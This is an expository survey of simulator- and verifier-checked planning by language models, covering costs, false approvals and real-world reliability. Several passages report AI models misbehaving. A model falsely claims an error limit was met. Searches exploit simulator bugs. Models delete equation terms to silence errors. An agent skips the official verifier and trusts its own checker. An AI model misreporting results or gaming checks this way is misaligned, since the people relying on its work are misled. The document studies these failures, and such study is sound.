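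Suppose independent attempts succeed 4% of the time, and feedback doubles this to q = 8% but adds m = 1,000 tokens to the prompt after each failure. If the initial prompt has n = 2,000 tokens, the model processes an average of n/q + m(1 − q)/q² = 168,750 input tokens to reach a success.

| Method | Cheap simulator | Expensive simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, one at a time (average) | $0.60, 8 minutes | $126, 50 hours |
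| Revision with feedback (average) | $0.59, 4 minutes | $63, 25 hours |
| 74 independent attempts at once (95% chance of success) | $1.78, 20 seconds | $372, 2 hours |

With the cheap simulator, doubling the success rate saves almost no money because the longer prompts offset the savings. Caching would change this by cutting the average cost to about 31 cents for revision and 51 cents for independent attempts. With the expensive simulator, tokens add little to the cost, so halving the number of runs roughly halves the bill. It would be worth spending several dollars on a better model or longer reasoning to avoid a single failed run.

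### o1 and cheaper models in 2024

The choice between a better model and more attempts became practical in 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, which reasoned at length before answering and cost far more per task. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) compared o1-mini with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini on calendar scheduling. o1-mini alone solved 94% of the test set for $2.70, while GPT-4o-mini solved 97% for $2.48 when run in a loop with a sound verifier for up to 50 rounds.

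The verifier in that comparison was a small program that cost almost nothing to run. With a simulator that cost $5 per run, a model that needed dozens of rounds would have been poor value.

Valmeekam's team also ran o1-preview in a loop of up to ten rounds. We can calculate the average cost of a solution by dividing their total bills by the number of tasks solved.

| Task | Solved alone | Solved in a loop | Cost per solution, alone | Cost per solution, in a loop |
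|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, long plans | 23.65% | 98.2% | $2.00 | $1.29 |
| Graph colouring | 64% | 94% | $0.83 | $1.19 |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% | $3.79 | $3.69 |
| Sokoban | 12.7% | 43.6% | $6.13 | $8.47 |
| Trip planning | 4% | 15.5% | $16.41 | $17.27 |

If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, the number of simulator calls per solution would stay the same however many rounds the loop allowed. It fell in Blocksworld, so feedback probably helped there. It rose in Sokoban, which is consistent with some tasks being far too hard for the model and using up all their rounds without being solved.

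All of these prices were high compared with those of ordinary planning software. On an easier set of Blocksworld tasks, o1-preview took 40 seconds on average, while Fast Downward, an ordinary planner, solved every task in about 0.12 seconds on a personal computer.

### Checking a long plan in stages

A plan with many steps doesn't have to run to the end before the first check. Zhao and colleagues consider a plan of n steps, each of which goes wrong with probability ε. A verifier checks the work every k steps, and if it finds a fault, the model redoes those k steps. If one check costs c times as much as writing one step, the average total cost is

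T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − ε)⁻ᵏ.

Frequent checks use too much compute, but if checks are rare, the model can build on its mistakes. When c and ε are small, the best interval between checks is close to √(c/ε).

In a test of the formula, GPT-6 Astra worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps and made an error in 4.9% of steps. With the cost of a check, c, assumed to be 1, the formula gives a total cost of 33.6 for checking every step, 24.4 for checking every fourth step and 38.0 for checking once at the end. The measured cost of checking every fourth step was 24.2. When c was raised to 4 and then 16, the best of the tested intervals rose to 8 and then 16 steps, as the formula predicted.

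This applies to simulators that have a fixed overhead per call, such as the time to load a scene. If the running time depends only on how much simulated time a call covers, and the simulator can save its state and continue, splitting the run adds no overhead. Zhao and colleagues show that checking after every step is then best.

### When the model chooses the simulator's settings

In engineering, the number of simulator calls can be a poor measure of the computation used, because one call can take a thousand times as much as another call to the same simulator. A simulation of heat flow along a bar, for example, divides the bar into cells and time into steps. In a common method, halving the cell size doubles the number of cells and requires four times as many time steps, so the run takes eight times as much computation.

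*SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can choose such settings well. A typical task is to find a grid just fine enough to give an accurate answer. The candidate is a simulator setting rather than a plan, but the loop is the same. The main results cover 11 simulators of fluids, heat, solids and plasmas, for which the researchers could calculate how much computation a run takes by counting arithmetic operations. They tested five models, the newest being GPT-5 from August 2025.

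In one version, with 2,643 tasks, the model had a single guess. In the other, with 2,304 tasks, it had up to ten trials. After each trial, it was told whether the result was accurate enough, how large the error was, and how much it had spent so far.

The comparison was a brute-force scan, which for most settings starts with a coarse value and refines it by a fixed ratio, such as doubling the number of cells, until two successive runs agree. For each task, efficiency is

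E = cost of the scan / cost of the model's runs

if the model succeeds, and zero if it fails. With ten trials, the top line is the total cost of the scan, so E = 1 means that the model did no better than a simple program. With one guess, it is the cost of the best setting alone, which is a harder standard. Cao's team averaged E over successful tasks only, using the geometric mean, which keeps a few huge ratios from dominating.

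| Model | Success, one guess | Success, up to ten trials | Efficiency, ten trials | Cost relative to scan, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 80.8% | 0.66 | 1.18 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.5% | 77.1% | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3-70B | 44.8% | 70.6% | 0.43 | 2.89 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.3% | 67.7% | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.7% | 66.1% | 0.37 | 2.08 |

Success rates rose from 45–62% with one guess to 66–81% with ten trials. The gain was largest when the task demanded high accuracy, where a lucky guess is unlikely. But when the models succeeded, they used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computation as the scan. The task selection favored the scan, because the researchers kept only tasks it could solve.

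In the last column, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B used slightly less compute than the scan overall, but a model can use less compute because it fails. In one heat problem, a model needed an error below 0.0003. It tried grid spacings of 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.025, which brought the error down to 0.000307. It then tried 0.024, 0.023, 0.0245 and 0.0248, none of which was better, and stopped, falsely stating that 0.000307 met the limit. The scan had found that a spacing of 0.01 worked. The model's eight trials together took 57 million operations, while a single run at half its best spacing, still coarser than 0.01, took 130 million.

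Cao and colleagues call this pattern blind exploration and describe four others:

- **Stopping too early.** One model set such a loose tolerance that the solver quit after a single iteration. The comparison run did the same, so the error came out as exactly zero, and the model accepted the result.
- **Not stopping.** In a fluid simulation, a model passed at its first trial but kept doubling the resolution, until the sixth trial failed. By then it had spent about 15,000 times the cost of the first run.
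- **Habitual values.** One setting in two fluid solvers should have been 1.0 in 87% of cases. Llama-3-70B chose 1.5 in all 134 of its cases.
- **Excessive caution.** A model used 1,000 simulated particles per cell in a plasma problem, 100 times as many as the reference, which made the run about 200 times as expensive as necessary.

More reasoning didn't solve these problems. On five of the simulators, GPT-5 showed no significant overall difference between minimal, medium and high reasoning effort. With ten trials and high accuracy requirements, minimal effort had the best success rate, 84.8% against 76.0% for high effort. In one example, GPT-5 chose a time-step setting of 0.4 with minimal effort and 0.3 with high effort. It gave similar general reasons for both choices, with no calculation linking either number to the task.

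One recommendation is for the model to call a scanning program instead of searching by itself. This works only if the model doesn't give the scan a bad starting point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the first guess and a scan took over, success rose by 8.6 percentage points, but the search used more computation. In one case, the model guessed 0.10 where 0.50 would have been enough, and the search used 13.8 times as much computation as the reference.

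Cao's team also ran Bayesian optimisation, a statistical search method, on the same tasks. It succeeded in 63% to 74% of them, depending on the accuracy required, and the language models averaged 73% to 76%. When the required accuracy was low, the reported efficiency was 2.13 for the language models and 1.05 for Bayesian optimisation. The language models' figure appears to contradict the main results, in which no model reached 1.

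The two sets of figures use different averages. The 2.13 is a plain average over the 11 simulators, including 16.81 for a two-dimensional heat problem. Without that problem, the average is 0.66 for the language models and 0.55 for Bayesian optimisation. A geometric mean over all 11 gives 0.77 and 0.59. Counting only successes also inflates the heat result. Qwen3-32B had an efficiency of 30.54 on that problem but solved fewer than half of the tasks. The language models therefore had a modest lead over Bayesian optimisation at low accuracy, but they still used more compute than the scan. Bayesian optimisation did badly partly because it tries extreme values early to learn more, and a very fine grid takes a lot of compute.

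A twelfth simulator, the widely used plasma code EPOCH, gave a more encouraging result for one model. The researchers kept it separate because they could measure its computational load only by running time. With up to ten trials, GPT-OSS-120B solved 95.1% of the EPOCH tasks at an efficiency of 3.53, far better than the scan. GPT-5 solved 77.7% at an efficiency of 0.20. A model can evidently save a lot of computation when its usual approach happens to suit the simulator.

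### Planning against a deadline

A controller for a power grid or a robot may have only seconds to decide, even if the simulator takes little compute. *Strategic Evaluation of Planning Strategies for LLM Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) studied this with a simulated power line that serves 40 households. When demand is too high, the controller asks some households to use less. Llama-3.3-70B could recommend a strategy and wrote the messages to customers, while ordinary code built the schedules.

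The controller could make one plan and stick to it, revise its plan after every step, divide the problem by area, or search by simulating several complete schedules and keeping the best. With no deadline, searching gave the best result in all five baseline runs, and dividing by area gave the worst.

The researchers then set deadlines of 2, 4, 8 and 30 seconds for each decision and assigned each strategy a fixed planning time. The controller first chose division by area, which was too slow for the 2- and 4-second deadlines and made nine late decisions per run. Adding a simple check for lateness switched the controller to step-by-step revision at 2 seconds and a small search at 4 seconds, and no decision was late. At 8 and 30 seconds the check had no effect, so the controller still used division by area, which was a poor choice.

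In a larger test with 144 scenarios, no strategy was always best. De Curtò and de Zarzà trained a statistical model to pick one and measured its regret, which is how much worse its choice did than the best strategy for each scenario. The average regret was 90.7, no better than always revising step by step. It fell to 29.0 when they first ruled out the strategies that would miss the deadline. A one-line rule did just as well, with a regret of 28.7. It chooses search if the deadline allows the 5.5 seconds that search takes, and step-by-step revision otherwise.

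Those planning times were assumptions, and real response times vary much more. In a separate test on a shared server, Llama-3.3-70B took a median of 2.46 seconds to choose a strategy, but 5% of its responses took about 23.68 seconds or longer. If slow responses occur independently, a loop with ten calls in sequence has a 40% chance of including at least one that slow. A controller that must act on time therefore needs a usable plan before the loop starts.

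## When the simulator approves a bad plan

The budgets calculated so far assume that any candidate that passes the check solves the task. Real simulators also give false approvals, which do more damage than false rejections because they end the loop with a bad plan.

### A ceiling on accuracy

Suppose each candidate is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts correct candidates at rate T and wrong ones at rate F. A candidate is then correct and accepted with probability pT, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)F. The loop returns the first candidate that passes, so the chance that a returned plan is correct is

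pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts make the loop more likely to return a plan, but they don't change the share of returned plans that are correct.

If p = 10%, T = 100% and F = 5%, then 100 of 1,000 candidates are correct, and all of them pass. Of the 900 wrong ones, 45 pass. So 100 of the 145 accepted plans, or about 69%, are correct. The table shows how the loop approaches this ceiling.

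| Attempts allowed | Returns a correct plan | Returns a bad plan | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 16.9% | 45.7% |
| 10 | 54.6% | 24.6% | 20.9% |
| 20 | 66.0% | 29.7% | 4.4% |
| 50 | 68.9% | 31.0% | under 0.1% |

The ceiling also depends on the difficulty of the task. With the same verifier, the ceiling is 95% when p is 50% but only 17% when p is 1%. Raising it to 99% at p = 10% would require a verifier that accepts only about one in 900 wrong candidates. False rejections lower the ceiling too, because the loop draws more wrong candidates before it accepts a good one. If the verifier in the example rejected half of the correct plans, the ceiling would fall from 69% to 53%.

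### Evidence from programming tasks

The formula is an application of Bayes' rule. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed its consequences for language models that write short programs. The verifier was a set of unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the output with the right answer. A program counted as correct only if it also passed a much larger set of tests. For many of the weaker models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt success rate, so these models could not match GPT-4o however many programs they wrote.

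Programs that pass only after several failures are less trustworthy than those that pass at once, because the failures make it more likely that the task is hard. In a simple model of Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues split the tasks into easy ones (58%), where 87% of attempts were correct, and hard ones (42%), where 13% were. Every correct program passed the tests, as did a quarter of the wrong ones. At these rates, a program that passes is correct 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% on a hard one.

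After two rejections, there is a 97% chance that the task is hard, and a program that passes on the third attempt is more likely to be wrong than right. If the penalty for a false approval equals the reward for a correct program, it is best to stop after two attempts, even when attempts themselves carry no penalty. In tests with real programs, where the penalty for a false approval was four times the reward for a success, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models.

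Iyengar reanalysed the same programs in October 2026 (*Sample, Mix, or Verify?*) and found that wrong answers from stronger models passed the tests more often, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a strong model writes so few wrong programs that most of those that pass are still correct. For example, with T at 100%, a model with p = 90% and F = 31% has a ceiling of 97%, while one with p = 10% and F = 1.5% has a ceiling of 88%. The false approval rate therefore depends on the model as well as the verifier, so an engineer who switches models has to measure it again.

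### Checking the same candidate again

Checking each candidate several times and taking a majority vote can lower the planner's maximum success rate. In an example from Iyengar, 40% of candidates are correct, and the verifier always accepts nine-tenths of these and always rejects the rest. Of the wrong candidates, 60% are convincing and pass any single check with probability 75%, while the other 40% pass with probability 5%.

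A single check accepts 90% of the correct candidates and 47% of the wrong ones, which gives a ceiling of 56.1%. A majority vote over many checks accepts every convincing wrong candidate, so the share of wrong candidates accepted rises to 60%. The share of correct candidates accepted stays at 90%, and the ceiling falls to 50%.

Taking a majority vote over repeated checks makes the more likely verdict on each candidate even more likely. The vote lowers the ceiling when it raises F by a larger factor than T. If every correct candidate in the example passed a single check with probability 60%, a majority vote would raise T from 60% to 100%, and the ceiling would rise from 46.0% to 52.6%.

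Both effects are possible with real verifiers. Iyengar used eight language models' verdicts on answers to maths and science questions. On the maths questions, at least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers. Going from one check to nine made almost no difference to the final accuracy there, but on the science questions it raised accuracy by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points.

Repeating an identical run in a deterministic simulator gives the same result. Repetition can help if each run uses slightly different friction or starting positions, though the benefit depends on the voting rule. In the example, accepting only candidates that pass all five checks would cut F to about 14% and raise the ceiling to 81%, because a convincing wrong candidate still fails a quarter of its checks. It would not correct for a fault that every version of the simulator shares.

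### From unit tests to simulators

Stroebl and colleagues point out that the formula holds for any verifier that makes mistakes. The rates they measured don't carry over to simulators, because the errors have different causes. Unit tests try a program on a few inputs, and a wrong program passes if none of those inputs triggers its fault. A simulator usually runs the task the plan is for, and a bad plan can pass because the simulated physics is wrong or the pass criterion omits something the task requires. In PHYRE, F is zero because the simulator defines the right answer. For a real robot, someone has to estimate F from real trials.

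The formula also assumes that candidates are independent, but in a loop with feedback each revision depends on earlier verdicts. Feedback can raise p, which raises the ceiling, but it can also raise F if the revisions move towards plans that the simulator wrongly accepts. Neither study measured this.

### Searches that exploit the simulator

The risk is greater when a system generates many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Iyengar proves that as the number of candidates grows, the system's accuracy approaches the share of correct candidates among those with the very highest scores. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits an error in the simulator and outscores every candidate that doesn't. The chance that the system picks such a candidate rises from about 1% with 10 candidates to about 10% with 100 and about 63% with 1,000.

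Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) ran into this problem when designing solar panel arrangements in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*. A flat panel catches little light when the sun is low, so they looked for three-dimensional arrangements that collect more energy over a day. A language model repeatedly rewrote a program that generated the arrangement. A simulator traced rays from small patches of each panel towards the sun at six-minute intervals from sunrise to sunset and added up the energy.

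The first search found designs about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of their panels had nothing holding them up. Light passed under these panels to the ones below. The simulator calculated only optics, so it did not reject these designs.

Google's coding agent Antigravity identified the fault and proposed a connectivity check. The check starts from the panels that touch the ground and moves from panel to panel through shared corners. If it can't reach every panel, the design receives a large penalty.

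The next search exploited the ray tracing by producing slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of overlapping panels, separated by gaps too small for the simulator to register. Rays passed through solid material as if it cast no shadow, so several panels could collect the same light. Other designs avoided shadows because their panels were outside the permitted volume. Brenner and colleagues added penalties for overlaps and enforced the boundaries.

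They repeatedly ran a search, had the coding agent and a human expert inspect the best designs, and patched the simulator or the scoring. This eventually produced valid designs. One collected 2.9% more energy than a human-designed open cube with the same limit on panel area. Another used 40% less material than the cube and collected 89% as much energy. These results are useful but far less dramatic than the first scores.

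Even with the patched check, the simulator doesn't model wind, and panels that share corners may be too weak to survive a strong one. The score also counts only direct sunlight in Boston on 21 June, a day the researchers chose for illustration. One design tilts many of its panels by exactly 19 degrees to match the noon sun's angle from vertical on that date, but in late December that angle is about 66 degrees.

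When researchers fix one exploit, agents often find another. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two teams of learning agents, not language models, that played hide-and-seek in the physics engine MuJoCo. At first, the hiders won by running away forever. After the researchers fixed that, the seekers eventually learned to exploit another fault in the physics, "surfing" on boxes to get around the hiders' forts.

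Some exploits are easy to find in advance. *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark in which language models design neutron instruments, first tests each family of tasks with probes that don't use a language model. A family must pass these tests before models' pass rates on it count as evidence of skill, and four of the benchmark's own designs failed.

### Simulations that run but solve the wrong equations

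Language models increasingly write the simulation as well as the plan. If the language model describes the wrong physical problem, even a flawless solver will give the wrong answer about whether the plan works.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, tested this with MOOSE, a widely used program for engineering simulations. A MOOSE input file lists the equation terms, boundary conditions, materials and starting state. Their benchmark, MooseBench, has 220 plain-language requests, each with a reference file written by an expert.

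In one version of the test, the models received error messages from failed runs and repaired their files. In another, they instead received feedback from a program that identified the equations in a file, compared them with a list the model had made from the request, and reported any differences. The table shows the shares of all 220 cases that ran with the right equations and with the wrong ones.

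| Model | Feedback | Ran, right equations | Ran, wrong equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Error messages | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Equations | 60.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Error messages | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Equations | 56.8% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Error messages | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Equations | 60.0% | 27.7% |

When models got only error messages as feedback, about half of the files that ran had the wrong equations. Repairs sometimes caused the problem. When a file referred to a material property that didn't exist, a model could stop the error by deleting the whole term that used it. In one example, the deleted term described change over time, so the repaired file ran but calculated a steady state.

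"Right" and "wrong" are approximate here. Song and colleagues counted a file as right if it scored at least 0.85 on a weighted comparison with the expert's equations. Their test for whether a file ran was lenient, since a file passed if it started to solve the equations, even if an error appeared later.

The comparison of equations can miss wrong numbers, so a file with the correct terms but a badly wrong conductivity can get a nearly perfect score. Among 766 imperfect files that the models wrote without feedback, 12.5% had errors only in such coefficients or materials, and these files scored 0.94 on average. A separate comparison of material properties caught some of these errors. The method also relies on the model's own list of equations, so if the model misreads the request at the start, its file can still pass.

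### Harm that appears later

A check can use the right rules and still approve a bad plan if it tests only whether each step is possible. Suppose a robot slices raw chicken on a cutting board, cooks the chicken, and then cuts salad vegetables on the same board without washing it. Every action succeeds, but the salad is unsafe. VAL would accept this plan if nobody had written contamination into the PDDL files.

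*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) introduces a symbolic kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects to detect latent failures. The simulator checks each action's preconditions and tracks hidden changes, such as bacteria passing from meat to a cutting board. When the plan ends, the simulator checks for contaminated or uncooked food and for appliances that are still on.

Six language models each planned 100 cooking tasks. Between 29% and 56% of their plans had at least one latent failure, and 20% to 45% had at least one that was irreversible, meaning no later action could fix it.

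The researchers then asked the models to consider the current state, the effects of the action and any hidden hazards before writing each step, and to change the step if they found a problem.

| Model | Plans with latent failures | With looking ahead | Change in latent failures per plan | Same reasoning settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56% | 17% | −69% | no |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29% | 20% | −72% | no |
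| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 24% | −26% | yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48% | 35% | −26% | yes |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 46% | 37% | −24% | yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 43% | −16% | yes |

The two largest improvements are not a fair measure of looking ahead, because those two models' reasoning settings also changed. GPT-5.4 ran with low reasoning effort in the baseline and high effort in the second test, and Claude Opus 4.6 used extended thinking only in the second test. The other four models kept the same settings, and their latent failures fell by 16% to 26%.

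The new prompt also gave examples of the hazards that the simulator checks for, including shared cutting boards and uncooked eggs. GPT-5.4's latent failures didn't fall when it received only the instruction to track the state, but they halved when it received only the safety checks. The models may therefore have needed a reminder of what to look for more than a better method of prediction.

Latent failures became more common when GPT-5.4 used a method called ReAct, which showed it the new state after each action and let it adjust its plan. Immediate failures, such as trying to pick something up with full hands, fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. Lu and colleagues explain that the feedback did not reveal hidden hazards, and replanning added actions that created more chances for them.

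A simulator can run the whole plan, check the final state and start again, so even an irreversible mistake does no harm if the check catches it before the robot acts. But the check can only catch a hazard that somebody has thought of and written a rule for.

### When the simulated world differs from the real one

Even a complete check of the right task can approve a bad plan if the simulated objects don't behave like the real ones. *SIMPACT* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated and real behaviour directly. Its system builds a simulation from a single colour and depth image. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro estimates properties such as mass and friction, proposes ten action sequences, and makes up to three revisions based on the simulated results. Gemini also judges whether a simulated run succeeded. A real robot arm then carries out the chosen plan.

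The supplement to *SIMPACT* compares how 100 plans performed in simulation and on the robot. There were 20 plans for each of five tasks, half from the full system and half from Gemini's initial proposals. The outcomes matched in 89 cases. In the other 11, the plan worked in simulation but failed on the robot.

The 89% agreement includes plans that failed in both the simulator and the real world, so it is not the chance that an approved plan will work. The full system succeeded in the real world in 35 of its 50 runs on these tasks, which puts the total number of successes between 35 and 85. With 11 false approvals, an approved plan worked between 76% and 89% of the time, and the simulator accepted at least 17% of the bad plans (11 out of at most 65).

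The errors were concentrated in tasks that depend on precise contact. The simulator wrongly approved four of the 20 plans for squeezing modelling dough into a square and three of the 20 for pivoting a box upright against another box. A small offset between the gripper and the centre of the dough was enough to spoil a squeeze.

A wrong estimate of friction can make the simulator approve bad plans or reject good ones. In a task where the robot must push a carton without toppling it, a simulator with too little friction shows the carton sliding safely wherever the robot pushes it, so it approves pushes that would knock over the real carton. With too much friction, the simulated carton doesn't move, so the simulator rejects good plans. The robot's success rate was 80% to 100% with simulated friction coefficients from 0.2 to 1.0, but 40% at 0.01 and zero at 10. Gemini's estimates were between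 0.3 and 0.5, so were good enough for this task.

Simulated and real results can agree much less when a program optimises heavily against the simulator. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that learned to walk in simulation, using a score that a language model had written. The real robot's forward speed was zero. The training hadn't varied physical properties such as friction, and the prompt for the score hadn't included safety instructions. Without those instructions, a policy can earn a higher simulated score by overexerting the motors.

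### When the errors can be repaired

The researchers found many of the errors and corrected some, which also supports a more optimistic view. Each correction relied on information that the original check lacked. A human expert and a coding agent reviewed the solar designs, a list of equations exposed faulty MOOSE files, and the kitchen simulator had explicit rules about contamination.

Real trials can provide this information too. When a plan failed on the robot, the system in *SIMPACT* could update the simulation from the new scene and plan again, up to three times. With replanning, three of six failed attempts at pivoting a box succeeded, as did both failed attempts at avoiding an obstacle. This method works when the failure is visible and the robot can safely try again, so it wouldn't help with contaminated food or a satellite that has already burned its fuel.

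Errors are harder to repair when the result looks correct. A floating panel is obvious in a picture, but a slightly wrong conductivity may produce a plausible temperature map. Testing can show that known exploits no longer work, but that does not mean none remain.

### When an imperfect check is worth having

An imperfect check can still be far better than none. An unchecked candidate from the model is correct with probability p, and one that the verifier has accepted is more likely to be correct whenever T is greater than F. In the example with p = 10%, if the verifier accepts one in 20 bad plans, an accepted plan has a 69% chance of being correct.

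Liu and colleagues measured how much an imperfect simulator helped their robot, running ten trials of each of seven tasks. When Gemini evaluated its own proposals without a simulator, the average success rate was 14%. Choosing the best of the initial proposals by their simulated results raised it to 46%, and revising the proposals raised it to 71%.

A verifier can lower an agent's success rate when the agent has only one attempt. Iyengar describes an agent that fixed 32.5% of a set of real software faults without a verifier. Adding a language model that rejected doubtful fixes lowered this to 25.1%, because the model rejected some correct fixes and the agent could not try again. With four or more attempts, a strict verifier became the better choice. The comparison counts returning no fix as a failure, so a verifier might be worthwhile even with one attempt if a bad fix did more harm than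 no fix.

Whether to act on an approved plan depends on how much harm a bad plan would do. If a correct plan has a value of 1 and a bad one has a value of −c, acting is better on average than doing nothing only when the probability that the plan is correct exceeds c/(1 + c). With c = 1, the threshold is 50%, so the verifier whose approved plans are correct 69% of the time is good enough. With c = 4, the threshold is 80%, and it would be better to do nothing than to carry out the plans it approves.

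## How reliable simulator-checked plans have proved

Researchers judge simulator-checked plans by three standards. A plan is valid if the verifier finds no broken rules, and valuable if it also achieves much of its purpose. It works in reality if it does the job outside the simulator. A plan can meet one standard and fail the next. For example, an empty satellite schedule is valid because a satellite that does nothing breaks no rules, but it isn't valuable because it achieves nothing.

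### Planning for satellites

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured validity and value separately in *AstroAgentBench*. They gave five agent systems 35 planning tasks, five from each of seven families. Each system combined a language model with software that let it read files and write and run code. The agents had two hours per task on an eight-core computer and could call a verifier without limit. The tasks were large, with a typical observation schedule covering 12 hours, more than 20 satellites and over 1,600 requests.

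In most families, the verifier recalculates the physics of the plan, such as orbits, camera angles and battery charge. An invalid or missing plan scores zero, and a valid one gets up to 100 points for its value. The last column of the table shows the best result from specialised solvers on the same tasks.

| Task family | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | Best solver |
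|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling observations | 72.91 | 72.03 | 71.44 | 58.45 | 36.44 | 75.95 |
| Allocating ground antennas | 69.45 | 66.14 | 60.23 | 60.36 | 37.54 | 61.59 |
| Choosing photographs | 61.92 | 61.92 | 60.91 | 43.96 | 37.47 | 60.92 |
| Designing a group of satellites that revisits its targets often | 69.58 | 73.36 | 70.95 | 76.50 | 0.00 | 70.98 |
| Adding relay satellites | 64.91 | 57.77 | 35.67 | 12.25 | 0.00 | 61.79 |
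| Covering whole regions | 72.08 | 73.15 | 35.79 | 21.22 | 17.73 | 86.44 |
| Stereo imaging | 68.91 | 0.25 | 13.00 | 19.16 | 0.00 | 96.05 |
| Valid plans, out of 35 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 26 | 23 | – |

The best agent beat the solvers in four of the seven families, by 1 to 8 points. On antenna allocation, GPT-5.4 also did best on the measure of unmet demand that specialists use, scoring 0.234 against 0.302 for the better solver (lower is better).

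These leads are uncertain. Each family had only five tasks, each agent ran once per task, and picking the best of five agents after seeing their scores favours the agents. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's stereo score runs from 34 to 94. The solvers' plans are also not known to be the best possible, since nobody has computed the optimum for tasks of this size.

The agents trailed most in stereo imaging and regional coverage. A stereo product needs two overlapping photographs of the same place, taken from suitably different angles. Two photographs can each meet every rule and still not form a usable pair, so an agent can submit a valid plan that receives no credit.

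Of the 175 runs, 22 (12.6%) ended with an invalid plan and 16 (9.1%) with a valid plan that scored zero. Claude Opus 4.6 also submitted five valid regional schedules that covered no ground but averaged about 21 points, because the scoring formula gives points for taking few actions and keeping the battery charged. Counting these, 12% of runs ended with a valid but worthless plan.

The agent submitted empty schedules by mistake. In one run, its file listed 64 observations but used a format the agent had invented, with a field called `roll_angle_deg` instead of the required `roll_deg`. The official verifier ignored entries it didn't recognise, so it read the file as an empty schedule, which counted as valid. The agent had written its own checker, which passed the file, and it never ran the official verifier on any of the five regional tasks.

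### More calls, worse plans

The number of verifier calls was a poor predictor of plan quality. This table shows the average calls per task in the two families where the agents trailed most.

| System | Stereo imaging: calls | Score | Regional coverage: calls | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8 | 68.91 | 8.2 | 72.08 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.4 | 0.25 | 11.6 | 73.15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.2 | 13.00 | 18.2 | 35.79 |
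| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.2 | 19.16 | 0.0 | 21.22 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.0 | 0.00 | 25.8 | 17.73 |

On stereo imaging, DeepSeek V4 Pro called the verifier more than five times as often as GPT-5.4 and scored less than a fifth as high. The extra calls don't necessarily do harm, since an agent whose plans keep failing has more reason to call the verifier again. Skipping the verifier was worse. In the five families for which Wang and colleagues give call counts, every system that skipped it on most tasks in a family averaged below 22 there.

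In the best runs, agents used the verifier to correct their own code. Agents usually wrote a program to compute orbits and viewing angles so that they could test many plans quickly by themselves. In one of the revisit tasks, the verifier rejected a plan by Claude Opus 4.6 because it required the camera to tilt 30.041 degrees, over the limit of 30. The agent concluded that its orbit calculations differed slightly from the verifier's. It switched to a more exact method, corrected its figure for the time satellites need to turn, and produced a valid plan in which ten satellites met every target's requirement.

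Successful agents also kept the best plan that had passed. In one relay task, an agent saved an empty but valid plan, then improved it step by step. When the verifier reported 55 moments when a requested connection was missing, the agent ranked possible new satellites only by how well they filled those gaps, and it reached full service. Kimi K2.6 sometimes failed to keep its best plan. In one revisit task, it found plans that passed with fewer satellites but left a weaker one in the file to be scored. In another, it met the target, started a riskier search, and ran out of time with a worse plan in place.

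Kimi's score of 0.25 on stereo imaging is a poor measure of its planning. The instructions gave a formula for aiming the camera sideways but didn't make clear which side counted as positive. Kimi used the wrong sign, so its cameras pointed to the wrong side of the satellite's path and the images didn't overlap as they should. The verifier accepted the schedules because each observation was allowed. When the researchers reversed the sign in two of them, the share of targets covered rose from about 1–2% to 89% and 97%.

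All these results come from simplified models of spacecraft. Wang and colleagues advise against using such agents in real missions without expert review and independent checks.

### Engineering designs

In *Toward Engineering AGI*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models on EngDesign, a set of 101 design tasks from nine fields, including control systems, robotics, building structures and computer chips. A typical task is to design a controller that keeps a tank of liquid at the right temperature. A simulator or another test program checks each design, which passes only if it meets every stated requirement.

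OpenAI's o3, the best of 12 models, passed 34.38% of its attempts without feedback. Four models then revised their designs on a subset of 71 tasks. After each round, the model received its previous design with the score, measurements and diagnostic logs. o3 passed almost 60% of these tasks after ten rounds.

Some of that gain probably came from having more attempts. o3 made three independent attempts at each of the original tasks. Of the tasks it passed at least once, it passed 61% all three times. Together with its average pass rate, this implies that it passed between 39% and 47% of all the original tasks at least once. With ten independent attempts, it would presumably have solved somewhat more.

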